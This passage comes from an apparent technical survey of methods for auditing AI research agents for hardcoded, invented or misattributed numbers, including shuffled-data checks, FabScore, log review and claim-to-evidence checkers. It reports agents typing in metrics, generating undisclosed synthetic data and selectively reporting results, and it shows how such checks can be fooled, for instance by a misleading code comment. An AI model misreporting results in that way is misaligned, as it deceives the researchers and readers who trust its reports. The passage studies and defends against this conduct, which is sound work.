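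The tests so far keep the agent's script and change its input. Another approach is to give the agent the altered data and let it write a new analysis. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* to find out whether an agent's conclusions rest on any signal in the data.

They used 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether smaller classes go with better school results. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, it completed 100 analyses of the real data and 100 of a version in which the researchers shuffled every column independently, destroying all relationships between them. In both sets, they made changes that shouldn't matter to a competent analyst, such as replacing the column names with generic labels or adding a sentence that the answer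 was probably yes.

The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check measures the area shared by the distribution curves for answers on real and shuffled data, from 0 if the curves are completely separate to 1 if they are identical. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, on class sizes, had an average answer of 55.8 but failed the overlap check at 0.28. A dataset on mortgage approvals had a lower average, 53.5, but passed both checks because its overlap was only 0.10. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a yes was not well supported for six of the 11 datasets, although a single run could produce a yes for any of them. In five of those six, the agent's average answer on the real data was a no, so this is not a 55% failure rate for the agent.

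The agent sometimes still found a strong relationship in shuffled data. In the cases the researchers inspected, it had misread statistical significance or had tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Both faults can occur even when a script computes every number from the data, so the checks cover faults that a search for hardcoding would miss.

They could also expose an agent that answers from memory, since its answers on real and shuffled data would overlap almost completely. But they can't show whether a number in a particular script was typed in, because each run produces a new script. They can also require many runs. Eight of the 11 classifications settled within five to ten runs on the real data, but the mortgage dataset needed about 100. With fewer than about 50 runs, the class-size dataset received its final classification less than half the time.

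*Inference after coding agents* (2026) reruns an agent for a different purpose, to correct the p-values it reports. The researchers tested the method on data where the true effect should be zero, in one case by adding a column for an experiment that never took place. For each of 102 datasets, they reran the agent on 240 permuted samples, each a tenth of the original size. To make sure the agent was analysing the data and not recalling the published study, they renamed every variable and changed the dates. They also searched the logs of all 24,542 sessions for the studies' authors and titles and found none.

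## Having a language model read the code

An auditor can also give a language model the text of the scripts and the reported numbers, usually with a description of the intended analysis, and ask which numbers have no computation path from the data. The model returns a verdict on each number, or on the whole set of scripts, with a written explanation. For version B of the regression script, a useful answer might look like this.

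```
reported   R2 = 0.98
verdict    hardcoded
evidence   regression.py, line 11: r2 = 0.98
path       print <- r2 <- 0.98   (x and y not used)
```

Some auditing models only read. Others work as agents, so they can also search files and run commands.

### Judging what a literal is for

The automatic checks follow fixed rules, and a programmer could correct many of their mistakes by reading a few more lines. A scan for literal numbers flags 0.065 whether the script prints it under "published baseline" or as the error of a new model, but a language model can use the heading to tell the two apart. A dataflow analysis that ignores conditions flags both a script that counts significant p-values and one that picks 0.98 or 0.12 according to the slope. A language model can recognise that only the second chooses between hardcoded results.

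A model can also follow a number from file to file. If `table.py` loads R-squared from `results.json`, the model can look for the script that wrote that file. If a Python script gets its answer from `fit.R`, the model can open the R file and find the hardcoded `cat(0.98)`. Nobody has to connect a Python analyser to an R analyser or write summaries of common library functions, because the model learned those languages and libraries in training.

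A language model's knowledge of software libraries has gaps. In the power-grid audit by Wu and colleagues, one program set an option to run a DC calculation, but the library silently ignored it. A model that relied on the option's name would accept the program.

Comments in the code can help or mislead. An agent may admit in a comment that it made up the data for a demonstration, and a model can use that admission, while a parser discards it. But an agent can also write this line:

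```python
r2 = 0.98  # from r2_score(y, fit)
```

A comment beside a hardcoded number might lead a language model to treat the number as calculated. The comment has no effect on a parser, which still finds a literal.

### Repeatability and proof

A language model generates its answer partly at random, so a second reading of the same script can produce a different verdict, whereas a literal scan always returns the same list. Changing the model or rewording the instructions can alter many verdicts at once. Anyone who wants to repeat an audit needs the exact model version and instructions, and may still get slightly different results.

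A language model may overlook a path from the data to a number, so its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A complete dataflow analysis can prove this.

Asking the model for file names and line numbers makes its flags easy to check, since a person can open the cited line and see the hardcoded value. A verdict that the code is clean is much harder to check, because someone would have to trace every reported number, which is the work the auditor wanted to avoid.

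### An audit of 335 reproductions

Kohler and colleagues used a language model to read code specifically for hardcoded results. Their agents rebuilt the tables of 48 economics and political science papers. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, had already classified all 48 as fully reproducible. The papers contained 222 usable tables with 14,214 filled cells.

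A language model first described each paper's methods, under instructions to leave out all numerical results. Another model call copied the tables, and the system then blanked every value and significance star. An agent received the description, the blank tables and the original data, and wrote a Python script to fill in each table. The researchers tested seven combinations of a language model and a scaffold, the software that lets a model open files and run commands. Depending on the combination, 75% to 91% of the agents' regression coefficients had the same sign as the originals.

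Blanking the tables kept agents from copying the published results, which they had often done in preliminary versions. It also limited what the audit could find, because an agent with no results in its workspace could type in only a guess, a number it remembered from training, or a number it had obtained by breaking the rules.

The researchers found no significant difference in grades between five papers published before the models' training cutoff and five published after it, but ten papers are too few to rule out an effect of memory.

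The agent could break the rules because the original papers and code were on the same machine, outside its workspace. A separate audit therefore searched the logs for forbidden file paths and web addresses, and GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, also reviewed the logs. The researchers inspected severe suspected breaches by hand and reran the agent if they confirmed one.

For the hardcoding audit, GPT-5.4-mini received all the Python scripts from a run (one agent's attempt at one paper), the description of the methods and the blank tables. The model looked for hardcoded results and rated the run on a scale from clean to severe hardcoding. If scripts were missing or incomplete, it marked the evidence as insufficient.

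The model rated 293 of the 335 runs in the comparison as clean. The other 42 (12.5%) may include runs with insufficient evidence, so the model flagged at most 42 for hardcoding. An earlier version of the paper reported 299 clean runs and 37 others. The change could come from new agent runs, a repeated audit or both.

Kohler and colleagues also compared how closely the two groups matched the published tables. They gave each cell a grade from A, for a difference of less than 2% from the original, to E, for a difference of at least 60% or the wrong sign. Missing values got an F. They then averaged the grades, counting an A as 5 and an F as 0. Clean runs averaged 3.03, about a C, and the others averaged 2.55.

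This comparison doesn't show that hardcoding lowered the grades. If a paper's data package lacks an important file, an agent is more likely both to type in a number and to get the rest of the table wrong, so its run could have scored badly even without the typed-in number. Weaker agents could produce the same pattern if they both hardcode more and compute less accurately.

Comparing clean and non-clean runs on the same paper would remove the first problem. The researchers used that method for a different question and found that doubling the text an agent generated was associated with a grade 0.17 points higher. Even then, a run's grade averages hundreds of cells, and the agent may have typed in only a few of them. Testing whether hardcoding raises grades would require comparing typed-in cells with computed ones. The earlier version of the paper concluded that there was no evidence that hardcoding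 inflated the grades. The current version calls its comparison descriptive and says it doesn't establish whether hardcoding affects individual outcomes.

The paper shows each agent's ratings in a bar chart without counts, so it doesn't give exact hardcoding rates. It also reports no human check of the ratings, so the rates of false alarms and missed cases are unknown.

Other parts of the study give some reason for caution. The same small model flagged too much when it reviewed the logs for rule-breaking. In another task, an agent running the larger GPT-5.4 identified where reproduced tables diverged from the originals, and a model then assigned each divergence a cause. Human checkers confirmed 49 of 53 divergences (92%) as meaningful, but only 33 of 49 causes (67%), and were unsure about another 10. When the researchers used a Claude model to assign the causes instead, the share of errors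 attributed to the agents changed.

Literals are easy to find in a script, but it takes judgement to decide whether one is an invented result or a legitimate setting, and to assign a cause. The 42 runs are therefore best treated as candidates for a closer look.

### FabScore

Chen and colleagues built a more elaborate auditor, FabScore, which judges every number in a paper separately. It uses a coding agent that can read and run the paper's code. The audit has four stages.

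The agent first extracts the claims. Each number in a results table, each figure, and each further numerical result in the text of the results section counts as one claim. The instructions limit extraction to values that the researchers "GET from running experiments, not values they SET", which excludes settings such as a batch size of 32 or a learning rate of 0.001. The same distinction separates a reported number from a harmless literal.

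Next, the agent does static analysis, reading the paper and the code without running anything. If the code plainly contradicts or supports a claim, the agent decides at this stage. It must cite the files or functions behind each decision. An image of a figure doesn't count as support unless the agent also finds the data that the figure plots.

The agent sends undecided claims to the execution stage if the repository contains code that could test them. It takes these claims one at a time, runs the smallest useful command and compares the output with the paper. If a results file is missing, the agent must try to regenerate it with the repository's own code before reaching a verdict.

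In the last stage, every claim receives one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper | Mock data replace a real dataset |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure | A typed-in score replaces an evaluation |
| Result fabrication | Data and procedure match, but the number doesn't | The paper gives a gain of about 10 points and the results file gives 2.2 |
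| No code files | Nothing in the repository relates to the claim | The code for one experiment is absent |
| Insufficient evidence | Relevant material exists but doesn't settle the claim | A saved score has no script behind it |
| Verified | Code, saved results or a new run support the claim | A rerun gives the reported accuracy |

If several kinds of fabrication apply, the label is the one that comes earliest in the course of an experiment. Data fabrication comes first, then experiment fabrication, then result fabrication.

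The reading stage is needed to catch hardcoded results, because version B passes a plain rerun. FabScore's instructions list hardcoded and randomly generated metrics as experiment fabrication, so an agent following them should catch versions B and D. It would probably verify version C when scikit-learn is installed, because the code then computes the value.

The instructions also forbid the agent to treat missing code as fabrication. A fabrication verdict requires code or output that contradicts the paper. This protects researchers who published an incomplete repository, but if someone fabricates a result and leaves out the script that shows it, the agent will mark the claim as unverifiable.

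### What FabScore found

Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 AI-generated papers that came with code. Ninety came from three automated research systems (AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS). The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required AI to be the primary author, though people could help. These were all 27 accepted submissions with available code and a sample of 27 rejected ones.

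The papers contained 6,978 claims. FabScore verified 50.0% of them, could not verify 28.8%, and classified 21.2% as fabricated.

| Source | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
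| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

FabScore found a much smaller share of fabricated claims in accepted conference papers than in rejected ones, but it left more than two-thirds of the accepted papers' claims undecided. Among the claims it could decide, 37% were fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones. Of the 54 conference papers, 38 contained at least one fabrication.

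Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS did best because it is newer and uses more advanced models and several cooperating agents. AI Scientist starts from working code and fixed datasets, which may explain why FabScore found no data fabrication in its papers. MLR-Agent, by contrast, has to write everything from scratch.

Experiment fabrication accounted for 1,174 of the 1,479 fabricated claims. The researchers had a Claude model sort FabScore's explanations by cause. Simulated or hardcoded values had replaced part of the experiment in 44.6% of these 1,174 claims. Wrong formulas or metrics accounted for another 24.0%, and code that skipped or reordered steps accounted for 18.8%.

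That 44.6% is about 524 claims, or 7.5% of all claims in the study. It is the study's closest figure to a hardcoding rate, but the category also includes problems other than typed-in statistics, such as a programmed simulation in place of an experiment with human participants. It also leaves out some hardcoded results, which the priority rule puts under data fabrication. A model assigned the causes using explanations it had written itself, and the human evaluation covered only the verdicts.

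Submission 307, the conference paper with the typed-in F1 scores, shows how the priority rule works. The scores in its code are 0.85, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.65. If the last three belong to the competing methods, the improvements are 18%, 25% and 31%, close to the 15–30% claimed in the paper. According to a comment, the code creates synthetic data for demonstration. FabScore classified the claim as data fabrication because the paper promised real data, so it isn't among the 524 claims even though the agent typed in the scores.

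Submission 220 reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, which its evaluation script generated by adding random noise to a fixed 0.85. FabScore's agent found the random number generator and compared the script with the paper's definition of the success rate. They didn't match, so the verdict was experiment fabrication.

A simple scan for matching literals would probably have missed both claims. The literal 0.85 doesn't match 85.5%, even as a percentage, and the range 15–30% doesn't appear in the list of F1 scores. A dataflow trace would have ended at literals in both cases, but it couldn't have shown that the code contradicted the paper's definition or its stated use of real data.

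### How reliable the verdicts are

To test FabScore, Chen and colleagues ran it on 30 of the papers with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Six people with experience in AI research checked the fabrications it reported. Two of them judged each report independently and then agreed on a verdict.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications reported | 144 | 337 |
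| Confirmed by the experts | 142 (98.6%) | 270 (80.1%) |
| Correct type, among those confirmed | 119 (83.8%) | 249 (92.2%) |

The two agents made different kinds of mistakes. Claude Code's verdict differed from the experts' in 25 cases, and in 18 of these it reported a result fabrication where the experts saw an experiment fabrication. It tended to stop once it noticed that a number didn't match a log, without finding the fault in the code that caused the mismatch. Codex's verdict differed from the experts' in 88 cases, and in 54 of these it reported an experiment fabrication where the experts thought the evidence was insufficient. The researchers used Claude Code for the full study because they considered false accusations the more serious error.

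The precision of 98.6% may be somewhat too high. The experts saw FabScore's verdict and explanation next to each claim, which could have made them more likely to agree. The claims are also not independent, since one faulty script can produce every number in a table. The 144 reported fabrications may therefore come from far fewer separate faults.

Nobody measured FabScore's recall. The experts checked only the claims FabScore flagged as fabricated, because searching whole papers for every fabrication would have taken too much work.

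The results suggest that Claude Code missed many fabrications. The experts confirmed 270 fabrications that Codex had found in the 30 papers, but only 142 that Claude Code had found. If both agents worked from the same list of claims, Claude Code found at most 53% of the real fabrications. The share would be lower if it found some that Codex missed, or if both agents missed others. The 21.2% rate in the full study, which relied on Claude Code, is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

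A model reader's verdicts also depend heavily on the model. Given the same papers, one agent reported 144 fabrications and the other reported 337.

### What reviewers of the paper alone had noticed

Agents4Science also used AI reviewers, so Chen and colleagues could check whether those reviewers had already raised the problems FabScore found. FabScore had reported 1,027 fabricated claims across 38 conference papers. A language model compared each claim with the paper's AI reviews and counted it as covered if a review both mentioned and criticised it.

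The reviews covered 142 of the 1,027 claims, or 13.8%. They covered 51.9% of the data fabrications and 32.5% of the result fabrications, but only 10.2% of the experiment fabrications, the type that includes most hardcoded results. The count is strict because a reviewer who expressed general doubts about a paper's experiments would get no credit for the individual numbers.

The reviewers relied mostly on the text. Of the 49 reviews that covered at least one fabrication, 63.3% noticed a contradiction within the paper, such as an abstract that disagreed with a table. Only two (4.1%) noticed a mismatch between the paper and the code. A hardcoded score may not contradict anything else in the paper, so a reviewer who doesn't open the code has little chance of finding it.

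### Adding the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested more directly how an auditor's accuracy depends on the material it receives. They checked two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing easy datasets, letting test data leak into training, misusing a performance metric, and running many experiments but reporting only the best.

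The last of these, selecting a method by its test score, is especially hard to see in a finished paper. Suppose a system tries five methods and reports only the one with the highest test score. The code behind that method and its score may be sound, so a reader needs the log of the other four attempts to see how the system chose. Luo and colleagues found that both systems favoured experiments with strong test results even when the training or validation results were weak.

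They then had a language model judge whether research by these systems contained such faults. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the final paper, about as often as a coin toss, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The logs helped most with the choice of datasets and metrics and with selective reporting. The code helped further with incorrect implementations and with evaluations that didn't match the paper.

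None of the four faults is hardcoding, so the 74% doesn't measure accuracy at finding typed-in numbers. But the researchers also found invented data, which they had not been looking for. In the test for leakage, they changed 20% or 30% of the labels at random without telling the systems, so even a perfect method should score no more than about 80% or 70% on the full test set. The AI Scientist v2 still reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%, according to the online science magazine Undark (2026). In several runs it had used only part of the dataset or generated a new one, and the final papers did not always disclose this.

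Checking for impossible scores can miss undisclosed changes to the data, as two runs of Agent Laboratory show. The highest possible score in both runs was 70%. In one, the system reported 71.00%, and the researchers found from the code that it had used only a subset of the data. In the other, it reported 66.00%, a plausible score that gave readers no reason to suspect a problem, but according to the logs it had created a synthetic dataset to speed up the work. Neither resulting paper mentioned the change.

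Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require and audit the logs and code of any research that an AI system carries out on its own. For the regression script, the code would be enough to expose versions B and D. Exposing version C would also require a record of the run, and an ordinary log of the script's output might not help, because the error handler prints 0.98 without reporting the failed import. The auditor would need a log of the agent's whole session that showed, for example, a failed attempt to install scikit-learn.

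## Matching reported numbers to recorded results

An auditor can also start with the report and look for the recorded result behind each number. The record might be an entry in a results file, a line in a log, or a row in a saved table. The auditor needs the report and the files from the agent's runs, but doesn't have to run the code or even understand it.

This check covers the last step of an analysis, in which the agent copies its results into the report. If the script writes an R-squared of 0.98 to a results file and the agent types 0.89 into the report, a scan of the script will find nothing wrong. The error shows up only when someone compares the report with the results file.

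### Searching for the value anywhere

The simplest method accepts a reported number if the same value occurs anywhere in the output. *OmniScientist* (2026), which presents an AI system for research in many disciplines, uses this method. The system rejects a result if any of its numbers is missing from the text the agent's programs printed. It also rejects a result if no program ran successfully, or if the agent never loaded the dataset from disk.

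This stops many agents that write down a number without running anything. But a misattributed number passes. In the earlier example, the R-squared of 0.91 from the draft data file is in the agent's output, so the search accepts it as the result for the final file.

Invented numbers can also match by coincidence, as in a literal scan, and the risk is higher here because output files usually hold far more numbers than a script does. If the output contains 500 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a random two-decimal value matches at least one of them 99% of the time. Using four decimals lowers that probability, but an agent that logs its progress while training a model can easily record 20,000 numbers, which raises it back to 86%.

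Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured the problem in papers written by AI agents. The search accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another, and most of these numbers were misattributed. The researchers also made 1,351 reported values wrong by raising each by seven units in its last decimal place, and 88% of the altered values still matched something in the agent's files.

### Where the unsupported numbers came from

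The papers came from a benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 15 tasks gives an agent a scientific paper, the paper's code and data, and a follow-up research direction proposed by a scientist. The agent is told to run the experiments and write a new paper whose numbers trace to the logs. Nine agents attempted every task, producing 135 submissions.

The benchmark's creators released each agent's working directory, so outsiders can look for the source of any number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did this by hand for 256 numbers from 18 submissions.

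| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A recorded result gives this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the extraction went wrong | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 existed somewhere in the agent's files. The researchers estimated this share at 81% after adjusting for how they had drawn the sample. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the baseline method's score. Another reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many of a certain operation, but the matching 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that a step had taken.

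Some of the six numbers with no source were quoted from earlier literature, and others seem to be values that the agent calculated while writing and never saved. A missing source therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent invented the number.

### The claim-to-evidence checker

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then built a program that tests whether a matching value belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses no language model, so it returns the same verdicts every time.

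The program first extracts the claims from the paper's source in LaTeX, a typesetting language, by collecting every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and values with only one significant digit, which match too many recorded results. It stores each remaining number with its context, which is the surrounding 160 characters in running text or the row label, column header and caption in a table.

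Next, the program collects only data files, logs and other plain-text output as evidence. It leaves out the paper, the agent's notes and the code, since a number's presence there doesn't show that an experiment produced it. It also gives each number in an evidence file a context, such as the column header in a table or the chain of names leading to a value in a results file. It sets aside bulk data, such as tables with more than 200 rows, because summary statistics rarely come from there.

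A recorded value u matches a reported value v with d decimals if it rounds to v:

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages, the program also tries 100u, so a recorded 0.0804 matches a reported 8.04%.

The program then measures how well the two contexts agree. Let C be the set of meaningful words around the reported number and E the set of words attached to the recorded one, including its file name. The overlap score is

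s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The numerator counts the words the two sets share, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic contexts that overlap with almost any other. If several recorded values match, the program keeps the highest score, S.

A reported value can still score high by chance, especially in a file full of similar numbers with similar names. The program therefore also scores ten decoys, which are false values made by moving the reported value up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place. If the reported value is 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 and keep the same context. The p-value is (1 + the number of decoys that score at least S)/11. It is 1/11, or about 0.09, when the reported value scores higher than every decoy, and at least 2/11, or about 0.18, otherwise.

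```
check(value, context, entries):
    matches = entries that round to value, except bulk data
    if matches is empty:
        return "untraced"
    S = highest overlap score among matches
    p = (1 + number of decoys scoring S or more) / 11
    if S >= 0.12 and p <= 0.1:
        return "certified"
    return "unattributed"
```

One paper in the sample says a measure of entropy rises "to 0.8749 bits". This value matches two recorded numbers. The better match, 0.87487, is stored as `half_chain_entropy_bits` and differs from the reported value by 0.00003, within the limit of 0.00005. Its overlap score is 0.38, no decoy scores as high, and the program certifies the claim.

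Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for one of its models. The files contain 24 matches, so a plain search would accept it. The best match, a configuration setting, scores 0.11, just under the threshold, so the program leaves the claim unattributed. The human annotators agreed with both verdicts, labelling the first number "traceable" and the second "wrong source".

The formulas also show how a misattributed number can go undetected. Suppose the agent analysed both the draft and the final data and saved two files.

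```
runs/draft/regression.json    {"r2": 0.91}
runs/final/regression.json    {"r2": 0.98}
```

The report contains the sentence "The final regression has an r2 of 0.91." If the program keeps the words "final", "regression" and "r2" as the context, the draft entry shares two of them. The two sets contain six different words in all, so the score is 2/√(6 × 3) = 0.47, far above the threshold. The decoys run from 0.81 to 1.01 in steps that skip 0.98, and none of them occurs in either file, so the program certifies the wrong number. The final entry, which holds 0.98, would have scored 0.77, but the program skips it because it scores only entries whose value matches the reported one.

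### How well the checker works

The annotators labelled 211 of the 256 numbers as real claims. The checker certified 85 of these, and 78 of the 85 (92%) were traceable. On eight submissions that the researchers set aside until they had fixed the rules, the checker was right about 27 of 29.

It certifies only a minority of numbers, though. Its coverage, the share of all real claims that it certifies, was 23% on those eight submissions. An estimated 57% of the numbers it did not certify in that sample, and 72% in the other, were traceable too, so a reader who took "not certified" to mean "made up" would usually be wrong. Many of the missed cases were due to context. When a sentence reports several results, many of its words are unrelated to the one being matched, which lowers the overlap score.

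The overlap score and the decoys prevent different errors. With the score alone, the checker was just as precise on the labelled numbers and found more of the traceable ones, but it certified 18.9% of the deliberately wrong values, compared with 1.3% when it also used the decoys. The decoys therefore matter most when an agent made up a number while writing the report.

The researchers compared the checker with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model saw the passage from the paper, the three best-matching records and the instructions the annotators had followed. The table covers the 129 real claims not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

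| Method | Accepted | Traceable among those accepted | Share of traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker and model agree | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

The model looks much better here because it found nearly all of the traceable numbers with the same precision. But it also accepted 19 of all 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can, then using a model to sort the rest for human review. The model can't replace the whole program, because it relied on the program to find the candidate records.

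The human labels have some weaknesses. Both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled, but only after the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, always towards "wrong source". The checker's true precision may therefore be a little lower than 92%.

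The team also ran the checker on 99 whole submissions with 14,577 claims. It certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6-Astra and 63% from GPT-5.6-Sol, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven agents. The reported values were almost always somewhere in the files. Even for the worst agent, only 6.6% matched no usable record.

### Hardcoding in the same benchmark

In the benchmark's own audit, GPT-6-Astra reads each submission and answers a list of questions about its integrity. It judged every submission four times, for a total of 540 judgments. Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke these down by question and combined the repeats into 2,376 verdicts, of which 469 were failures.

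The check that the paper matched its code failed in 52% of cases, and the check that its numbers traced to the logs failed in 38%. Checks for hardcoded values failed in 1%. Lee and colleagues counted by submission and found a similar pattern. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 of the 135 submissions, while only two presented hardcoded results as computed.

This is some evidence that hardcoding was rare among these agents, which were among the strongest available in August 2026 and had no time limit. But the 1% is the rate at which one language model reported hardcoding, and nobody compared its verdicts with a human reading of the scripts. Verdicts can differ considerably between judges. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of 30 submissions on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six of them.

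The hand-labelled numbers don't show whether a result was hardcoded either. The annotators called a number traceable if a results file gave that value for the right quantity, and they didn't check how the value got into the file. If an agent had run version B and saved the output, its R-squared would have counted as traceable. The finding that misattribution is more common than fabrication therefore concerns the step from the results files to the paper, and hardcoding usually happens before that.

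### Numbers that cite their sources

Much of the checker's difficulty comes from guessing which record a number refers to. An agent can remove the guesswork by citing the source of each number as it writes. An annotation for the regression might look like this.

```
R-squared is 0.98.
    source: results.json    quote: "r2": 0.98
```

A simple program can then open the file, confirm that the quoted text is there, and compare the two values. It fails any number that has no citation, and it needs no overlap score or decoys.

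In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested this approach on deliberately damaged results. Dong started with 74 correct programs for small scientific calculations and made each into a package containing the program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file that cited the log, and a short report that cited its sources. Each package had a clean copy and a copy with one fault.

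In 49 of the faulty copies, the files didn't match. For example, the report might have two digits swapped, or a value might have the wrong sign. In the other 25, Dong put the same wrong number in the log, the results file and the report. Some of these numbers were a thousand times too large, and others were off by 5%.

The citation-checking program and some related rules flagged all 49 inconsistent copies, but none of the 25 consistent fabrications and none of the clean copies. This split follows from the program's design, because it tests whether the files agree, and the files in a consistent fabrication do agree.

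Dong also had a language model read each package four times. It flagged 23 of the 25 consistent fabrications, 21 for a sound reason and two because of its own calculation errors. It usually worked out the answer by hand from the code and the inputs. In one case, it calculated that a measure of the difference between two distributions should be 1, but the reported value was 1,000. Its results on the 49 inconsistent copies are weak evidence of its own ability, because its prompt already included the program's findings.

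The model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean copies. Dong read these flags and found that eight were correct. Most of the eight pointed to a sentence in the report that named a file as the source of the program's inputs, when the inputs were in the code that called the program. Dong had missed this mistake when building the copies. Of the other four flags, three rested on wrong calculations and one on a syntax error that didn't exist. Counting all 12 as false alarms would have tripled the model's apparent error rate.

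Rerunning the programs exposed all but four of the faults. In those four, the correct output was very close to zero, and Dong compared the numbers with a NumPy function that by default ignores differences below about 10⁻⁸. If the true value is 3 × 10⁻¹², a reported number a thousand times larger still passes.

These were small calculations, and Dong planted the faults. A model can work out a ten-element calculation by hand, but not a regression on 50,000 rows. The study also leaves open how well citations expose misattributed numbers. A report that gives 0.91 for the final data but cites the draft's results file would seem to pass, because the number matches the quotation. The file name would still appear next to the number, where a reader could notice it.

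### The gap before the results file

Suppose version B saves its results before the agent writes the report.

```python
r2 = 0.98
with open("results.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump({"slope": slope, "se": se, "r2": r2}, f)
```

The report gives R-squared as 0.98 and cites `results.json`, which contains `"r2": 0.98`. The value and name match and the citation is accurate, so the number passes every method in this section. Versions C and D pass in the same way, since the file records whatever the script produced.

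Version B is also harder to catch than Dong's fabrications because its results still match the files after a rerun. In Dong's cases, the program still computed the right answer, so a rerun produced results that differed from the files.

The same gap lets invented data through. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining the results of several feeding trials into one analysis. The tables in one source were images that it couldn't read, so it assumed a baseline weight gain of about 2,800 grams and made up the averages for each group from there. It then ran a standard formula on them and reported effect sizes with confidence intervals and p-values. The formula really did produce those statistics, and a search of the output would find each of them. (The agent did label this step a "reconstruction" in its code, and some of the other numbers it used were real.)

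Matching establishes only that the report agrees with the results file, so an auditor also has to check the code to establish that the file came from the data, for instance by tracing the saved value back through the script or by rerunning the script on altered data. The auditor should also delete the results file and let the script create it again, because an agent can write `results.json` by hand without running anything.

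*What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026), a paper about how benchmarks extract answers from language models, comes with a program that does part of this matching. The program reruns the scripts behind the paper's numbers, stops if any script fails, and compares each number with the fresh output. It ties a number to a named field when the value alone would be ambiguous. A second program plants known errors and checks that the first finds them all. The paper claims only that these checks establish "manuscript—artifact agreement, not artifact correctness".

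*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a research system that checks both the code that produces results and the paper that reports them. Before running an experiment, the system scans the code for hardcoded metric values. During the run, a separate program that the agent can't edit reports the metrics. The system stores every value by experimental condition in a registry that the writing agent can read but not change. It then compares numbers in the finished paper with the registry values for the same condition. If a number in the abstract or the results has no match, the system rejects the paper.

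When Liu and colleagues switched off the registry, the number of papers that scored high enough for acceptance rose from three to five out of ten. A manual check found that three of those five contained values that no run had recorded. The sample is too small for the exact rates to mean much, but the result shows why a reviewer who sees only the paper might prefer one produced without the registry.

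The registry didn't prevent every uninformative result. One paper compared eight ways of testing a model on small samples, and its experiment returned a bias of exactly zero for all eight. The paper passed the number check because the zeros were real logged values, even though they left no differences to compare. Catching the problem would have required someone who understood the research question.

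### Letting code insert the numbers

The agent can leave a reference to a result in the text instead of retyping it, and a program can fill in the value when it builds the document.

Quarto, a publishing system for scientific documents, does this with inline code. The author writes a short expression in a sentence, and Quarto replaces it with its value.

````
```{python}
r2_text = f"{r2:.2f}"
```

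R-squared is `{python} r2_text`.
````

If the earlier code is version A, the sentence reads "R-squared is 0.98". If someone deletes the last row of the data and rebuilds the document, the number changes to 0.96 without any edits to the text. *Example Quarto manuscript* (2022) shows this with a made-up clinical trial. The number of subjects in the text changes from 99 to 159 and then 209 as new batches of data arrive, and the averages change too.

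Inline code prevents copying mistakes, and it prevents stale numbers as long as someone rebuilds the document. According to Quarto's *Inline Code*, an ordinary notebook editor won't update inline expressions, so the author has to tell Quarto to run the notebook.

Inline code doesn't prevent hardcoding. In Quarto's own example, the code sets `radius = 5`, and the finished sentence gives the radius of the circle as 5. This is fine for a circle whose size the author chose, but `r2 = 0.98` would be inserted into the text in the same way. Inline code doesn't prevent the use of invented data either. The clinical trial document computes every average properly, but from measurements that a script generated at random. The manuscript discloses this, but the inline code would insert the same averages without the disclosure.

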